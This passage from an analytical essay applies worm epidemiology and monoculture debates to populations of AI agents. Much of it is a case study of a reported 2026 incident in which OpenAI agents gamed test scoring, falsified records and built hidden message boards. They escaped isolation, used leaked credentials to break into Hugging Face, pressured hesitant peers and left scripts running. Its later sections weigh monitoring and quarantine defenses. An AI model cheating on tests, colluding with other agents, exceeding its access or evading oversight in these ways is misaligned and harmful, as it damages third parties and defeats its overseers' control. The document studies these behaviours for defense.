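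In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, Geer (2004) debated Scott Charney of Microsoft, who later proposed the Internet quarantine. Geer said that machines form a monoculture once the number sharing a vulnerability passes a critical threshold, even if they differ in other ways. For Slammer, that threshold was about 250 machines if each stayed online for an hour. The worm infected 75,000 machines, a small minority of the world's computers.

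This makes the proposed cap look too high. Halving the number of vulnerable machines would have increased Slammer's doubling time from 8.5 to 17 seconds, but the worm would still have infected nearly all the remaining vulnerable machines. The cap would have kept half of a critical industry running during an attack on the other half, which is valuable, but it would not have prevented the outbreak.

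### Are uniform systems easier to defend?

The most common objection was cost. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), compared companies to airlines. Airlines standardize their aircraft because a uniform fleet is cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, even though one design defect could ground all of it. RedMonk's *Monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) argued that a company that adds a second operating system gives its staff a second set of security flaws to watch.

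Bruce Schneier, who wrote *CyberInsecurity* with six others, later accepted part of this objection. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by less expert administrators.

Machines running the same software can also help one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that copies of the same program watch for attacks together and warn the rest when one detects something. Vigilante depended on the same kind of uniformity because each machine tested alerts on its own copy of the software.

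Geer's best reply was about flaws that only attackers know about. Owners can't patch these, however well they manage their machines, and a monoculture exposes every machine to them at once. Even for known flaws, patching is never quite finished. Geer cited a finding by the scanning company Qualys that patching has a half-life, meaning that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines in each fixed period. At that rate, reducing Slammer's 75,000 vulnerable machines to 250 would take just over eight half-lives.

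A shared update can also cause widespread failure without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In *When monoculture leads to monofailure*, Zuckerman (2024) blames the pursuit of efficiency for making computing so fragile. A faulty update to an AI model can likewise break every copy overnight if the company updates them all at once.

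One reader of Schneier's essay answered the cost objection by arguing that a farmer can grow one or two varieties of potato as long as other farmers grow different ones. Similarly, each company could standardize on one system while its neighbors standardized on others. This would keep most of the savings from standardization and limit a national cascade, but it would not protect a company whose own system was attacked. It would also require coordination, since every company has a reason to choose whatever its customers and suppliers use.

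### Whether a few variants are enough

Schneier had two other doubts. The first was that computers with the same operating system already differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. The second was that two operating systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America.

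A short calculation shows when a few variants would help. Suppose a population consists of n equally common variants, and a worm can infect only one of them. Only one contact in n can then succeed, so the reproduction number falls from R to

R/n

and the outbreak dies out if n is greater than R. Stopping Slammer, with an R of about 295, would have taken nearly 300 kinds of database software. For the assistants running Kimi-K2.6, with an R of 2.1, three kinds of model would be enough if the other two resisted the attack completely. Schneier's doubt is therefore much stronger for fast worms than for agents that infect only one or two others.

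Schneier also argued that a mixed network is less secure because it is only as safe as its weakest part. Whether that matters depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of being vulnerable to some new harmful text, independently of the others, and a company divides its agents equally among its models.

| Models in use | Chance that at least one is vulnerable | Chance that all are vulnerable |
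|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

The expected share of vulnerable agents is 10 percent in every row, but using more models makes small incidents more likely and total failures rarer. If one infected agent can do all the damage, for example by leaking a password that the whole team uses, the company is safest with one model. If the worst outcome is losing every agent at once, including those that check the others' work, the company is much safer with five.

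### Worms with several exploits

A worm can also have more than one way to infect computers. The Morris worm had versions for two kinds of computer, Sun workstations and VAX machines, and Nimda could exploit any of five weaknesses. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) predicts that an attacker's effort will rise with the number of software variants, though not by the same amount for each added variant.

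Geer replied that a more diverse environment would demand more skill from attackers, most of whom were amateurs. He added that a worm with several exploits often leaves the same back door on every machine it infects, which makes the machines more alike than before. This describes the danger well but doesn't answer the objection, because diversity gives less protection against a worm that can already infect several kinds of machine.

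The same problem could arise with agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for a text that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants took 4,002 test runs. A separate text for GPT-OSS-120B assistants would have added only 109 runs, or 3 percent. Finding one text that worked on both might take far longer, but nobody has measured this.

### Diversity made by machine

Forrest and colleagues had proposed making random changes to each copy of a program. This avoids most of the cost of diversity, because companies can buy and manage a single system while an attacker faces many slightly different ones.

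The best-known method is address space layout randomization, in which the operating system puts parts of a program in random places in memory each time it starts. An exploit like Slammer's has to direct the processor to a particular place, so the attacker has to guess. With 256 equally likely layouts, a worm that always made the same guess would succeed on one machine in 256. Slammer's R would have dropped from 295 to about 1.2, almost low enough to stop it.

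However, a wrong guess about the layout usually crashes the program, so randomization replaces a takeover with an outage. Its protection also depends on the number of possible layouts, since an attacker who can keep trying will eventually guess correctly.

The US Air Force had to weigh all this when it planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. In October 2007 it asked a group of experts to discuss the risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University wrote up the findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They divided attacks into three classes, and the table's last column gives a counterpart for agents to each class.

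| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniform software | Counterpart among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Helps, because experts can check one standard setup carefully | An unnecessary permission or a forgotten shared folder |
| Technology | Flaws in the software itself | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere | A text that misleads a particular model |
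| Trust | Machines' willingness to accept requests from others in their group | Helps, because the attacker has fewer different ways into the group | An agent that acts on an infected colleague's message |

Birman and Schneider recommended going ahead with uniform desktops because they believed configuration mistakes were the most common weakness. They expected attackers to turn to software flaws and misplaced trust once those mistakes were gone, so the Air Force would also need to randomize its software and reduce how much its machines trusted one another. Birman and Schneider (2009) again defended this combination of uniform software and automated diversity in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*. Their advice depends on how common each class of attack is, and they acknowledged that researchers without access to classified information had no good data on this.

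For agents, too, a standard setup helps only if someone has checked it. In mini-SWE-agent, an unchecked default let every container reach the others over the network.

Birman and Schneider identified another limit of randomization in their workshop report, and it matters more for agents. Randomization protects details inside a program but not the meaning of the requests the program accepts. If a widely used standard allows an email to run code, every program that follows the standard will run it, however its memory is arranged. Ordinary language is a standard of this kind for agents, because models from different companies all have to understand a request to send a file or finish a colleague's work.

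Operators could still randomize some details, such as the marks that separate a document from an agent's instructions. This might stop an attack that relies on an exact string of characters. It would do little against a request that sounds reasonable, because an agent has to understand such requests to do its job.

### What copies of one model have in common

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they start with the same abilities and weaknesses. But each has its own instructions, task and memory, which can lead to very different behavior. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model competing tasks. Each had to translate a shared program into a different programming language, and they ended up deploying self-replicating malware against one another.

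Jia and colleagues' experiments on prompt injection showed that differences in context also affect whether an agent obeys a harmful text. A population of one model is therefore less uniform than its weights suggest, much as Windows computers differed in their settings. But agents that read the same company instructions and use the same shared memory have much of their context in common, and an infection makes them more alike by adding the same goal to each one. Geer's remark about back doors applies well to this case.

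Conversely, agents with different models may still share a weakness in the software around them. *Personality self replicators* points out that small text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, define an OpenClaw agent. *AgentWorm* spread through one of these files on all five models tested. Switching from one of those models to another would have changed the odds of infection, but the worm could still have spread through the file. To find out whether a group of agents is a monoculture, an operator has to compare their models, software, standing instructions and memories separately.

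### When different models make the same mistakes

Diversity also helps less if different models have similar weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made very similar errors even when their companies and designs differed.

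One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same public text. Choosing a wrong answer in a test is different from adopting a harmful goal, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often an attack on one model works on another. It does show that models from different companies can't be assumed to be independent.

Shared weaknesses can be added to the earlier formula. Let c be the adoption rate in the other models as a fraction of the rate in the model an attacker designed the text for. With n equally common models that mix evenly, R becomes

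R × (1 + (n − 1)c)/n

With three models, an original R of 2.1 falls to 0.7 if the other two are immune (c = 0), but only to about 1.05 if they adopt the behavior a quarter as often (c = 0.25). With c at 0.6, it falls to 1.54. Adding more models can never bring it below the original R × c, which is 1.26 when c is 0.6, so the outbreak could continue however many models the population has.

*AgentWorm*'s results suggest that c can be high. An equal mix of its five models, with an average attack success rate of 0.63, would be easier to infect than a population running only Kimi-K2.5, with a rate of 0.40. Diversity is most useful when nobody can predict which model will resist the next attack, which is often the case because a model that resists one harmful text may adopt another.

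### Attackers that adapt to each target

The argument for diversity assumes that attackers must do extra work for every new kind of target. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that uses a language model to choose an attack for each machine it encounters. Like Slammer, it spreads by breaking into computers rather than by persuading other agents.

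The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, ran the worm 15 times for a week on an isolated network of 33 machines with a mix of Linux, Windows and smart devices. On average, it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. A worm built to attack only one of these systems could not have spread to the others.

Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one common weakness. Their result shows that a mixture of systems is weak protection when each has a flaw an attacker can find, but it doesn't show how the worm would do against well-maintained computers. The mixture may still have slowed the worm, which took a week to reach about 20 machines, though the experiment had no uniform network for comparison.

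In Anthropic's report on AI worms, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a small model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware and work out how to use unfamiliar devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps needed to copy themselves, but they make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

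Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect such a worm to spread slowly, taking days to double. At two days per doubling, it would take more than a month to grow from one device to the 75,000 that Slammer infected within minutes. Defenders would have time to respond, but they would have no central point from which to shut the worm down.

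An infected agent might adapt similarly, by choosing different arguments for different recipients. Neither study tested this. If agents can do it well, c will be higher than experiments with a single fixed text suggest, and mixing models will give less protection.

### What an experiment on mixing models would have to show

Harmful behavior can cross from one model family to another. In RogueHandoff-20, for example, GLM and DeepSeek models continued the unsafe work of a Qwen model. But such tests don't show whether a mixed population has smaller outbreaks than a uniform one. A useful experiment would keep the tasks and contacts the same and compare the mixture with a uniform population of each model in it. Smaller outbreaks in the mixture than the average across the uniform populations would be evidence that diversity itself helps. If the mixture only did better than the most susceptible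 model's population, the result would show little more than the benefit of adding a better model. The attacker should be allowed to search for texts that work on the mixture. The experimenters should also try both mixed teams and teams that each use one model, since who contacts whom can determine whether R is above 1. They should also measure how much useful work each population completes, because a mixture that limits outbreaks by disrupting cooperation may not be worth using.

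## A test case: the message board shared by OpenAI's agents in 2026

In most experiments on harmful behavior among agents, researchers plant the first case and decide which agents can contact each other. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had an unplanned outbreak. Agents working on separate tests found ways to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August with a longer technical report. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

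### From a request for a file to an intrusion

The message board began during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in an internal service that OpenAI's agents used for installing software, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. An internal team noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to the board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

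On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, which happened to erase the board. The leaders handling the crash had not realized that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had a new board.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called the flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

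Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted the first message on what became the main board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 of them had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

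The agents got out of their test environments and reached the internet. Many hoped that files at Hugging Face would show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found online, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 took part in the intrusion, which exposed private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion a day later.

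In a separate episode, OpenAI's agents used DSEWiki, a public wiki, as a message board. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its edit history, which contains about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways to get around restrictions.

### How good the evidence is

The main events at OpenAI and Hugging Face are well documented. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had, and they estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

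The agents' motives are less certain. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, read most of them. Sol made mistakes and often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Did agents learn the behavior or find it alone?

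Copies of one model that face the same obstacle may independently have the same idea, which can look like contagion. Several parts of the incident fit this explanation. On 8 July, agents started two boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the main board did not know about the other. Neither founder could have learned from the messages on the old board, because the rebuilding had erased them.

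Personal mailboxes on the main board have a similar history. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent also found the board too crowded to read easily and apparently invented the mailbox again. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came about eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and made its own.

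Agents also falsified parts of their own records to try to deceive the scoring software. At least three seem to have managed this before the agent whose method spread. That agent had posted ready-to-use code, which may be why others adopted its version. At least 30 agents had used such methods by the end of the day, and at least 96 by the end of the period the investigators studied.

Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI found that some agents had used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced this. The internal research model behind most of the intrusion had been trained while the original board existed. Erasing the board's messages could not remove a habit stored in the model's weights, so every new copy would have started with that habit without getting it from another agent.

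The intrusion itself provides stronger evidence for learning. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, over 90 percent were. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it."

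Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, most of which had more than one motive. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The most likely explanation is that most agents already wanted to cheat, and the board gave them a target, the means and a sense that the attack was acceptable.

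This evidence isn't enough to calculate a reproduction number. The transcripts come from agents that used the board, so they can't show how many others saw it and left. The 90 percent figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and these were probably more willing to join than newcomers. OpenAI quotes some agents that refused to take part but doesn't say how many refused.

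The board's early growth also doesn't look like a simple epidemic. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, but after six hours only 76 had. If every participant had recruited others at a steady rate, the second three hours would have added far more than 23 agents. Agents usually found the board while searching the shared service for a way to cheat, so its growth probably depended more on how many were searching than on how many were already posting.

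Wu and colleagues point out that agents' shared use of the wiki does not show how they found it. They may have had a hidden channel, received similar task materials, discovered the wiki independently or come across information on the public web. Researchers could distinguish learning through a board from independent discovery by running the same tasks with and without one and comparing how often agents attack outside systems.

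### What each worm defense might have done

Nobody tested worm defenses against this incident, so what follows is inference from the two investigations.

Throttling would have hindered file sharing more than the exchange of ideas. Agents had to split an average file into about 180 entries, so posting one would have taken 30 hours at one entry every ten minutes, the rate HP's researchers suggested for new email addresses. But the same limit would have allowed 144 short messages a day. The average participant sent only about 50 in total, and a single message was enough to share the Hugging Face credentials with everyone.

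An alarm based on volume would have been more useful. The agents needed the service only to download software, yet they wrote about 1.2 million entries to the main board. In this case the spread produced enough abnormal traffic to crash the service in early July. A monitor that counted each agent's entries could have raised the alarm well before then.

Segmentation would probably have been the best protection. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, but they all used the same service. A separate copy of the service for each test would have removed the main board. In early July, OpenAI instead closed the routes it knew about, and agents soon found others. Passing a random marker between test runs, as Wu and colleagues recommend, reveals only the channels that the testers think to try, and the agents used several features of the service as well as outside websites.

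Isolated agents could still have cheated, but less successfully. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. To help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, which an agent unable to share its results would have had no reason to do.

Events in July also show why a quarantine has to cover both agents and documents. The rebuilding erased the messages, but the agents still had the habit of leaving them. On 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the intrusion, stopped at once for unknown reasons. Activity fell, but their files remained. A week later, agents running a different model found keys and code in those files and used them to regain administrator access to the service.

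There was time for an earlier quarantine, since more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. The agents could not be relied on to raise an alarm. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none did.

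Immunization might have made a large difference. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in early experiments. But OpenAI does not say whether other agents were encouraging them to attack. If none were, the protection could be weaker on a busy message board, as the RogueHandoff-20 results suggest.

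Resisting one harmful idea also did not lead an agent to resist others. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, the agent that had posted the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security.

Diversity among OpenAI's own models would probably have helped little. The internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. One can't tell which model joined more readily without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. But Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks, and agents running a third model used the files left behind. Models from other companies might have behaved differently, though Wijk and colleagues note that those companies' agents have improvised message boards too. Any mix of models would also have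 shared a weakness, because all the agents would have faced the same impossible tasks.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its response in the August reports and in two other documents, *Securing our frontier model training environment* and *Managing frontier AI risk*. Most of the changes have close counterparts among the worm defenses.

| Change | Closest worm defense | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
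| Training environments with no live internet access | Segmentation | Keeps agents away from outside systems |
| Tests for communication between tasks meant to be isolated | Segmentation | Finds paths that nobody knew were open |
| Training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized channels | Immunization | Makes adoption less likely |
| Wider monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Detection for quarantine | Finds harmful behavior sooner |
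| A central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order | Quarantine | Shortens the infectious period |
| Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | No close counterpart | Reduces the number of first cases |

The last change matters because much of the activity came from unsolved tasks. An agent that can report that its task is impossible has less reason to look for a way to cheat, and so less reason to look for a message board. Worm defenses have no close equivalent, since a worm doesn't need a difficult task to start spreading.

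Training agents to distrust unauthorized instructions addresses cases like the agent that attacked because a stranger had posted "GO". It works only if agents can tell which channels are authorized, and it does not protect them from infected teammates. The agents on the board had some reason to cooperate, because OpenAI trains its models to work together when they have an official tool for it. OpenAI believes their habit of improvising channels grew out of that training.

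The new monitoring covers more of OpenAI's work and has two stages. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), small classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The second stage can remove many false alarms before they reach a person.

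For the most serious alarms, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging the activity, and expects them to pause it if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A halt could therefore take about an hour, and the 35 seconds would be only 1 percent of that. Even 35 seconds would have been too long with Slammer, but the agents' attack grew more slowly. An agent first read files on a Hugging Face server at 4:38 a.m. on 11 July (UTC), and the largest number joined the attack between 8 and 9 a.m., so a halt after an hour would have come before most of them joined.

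Stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop programs it has already started. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had left scripts running that could post to the board after the agents had finished. A complete quarantine would also have to shut down those scripts.
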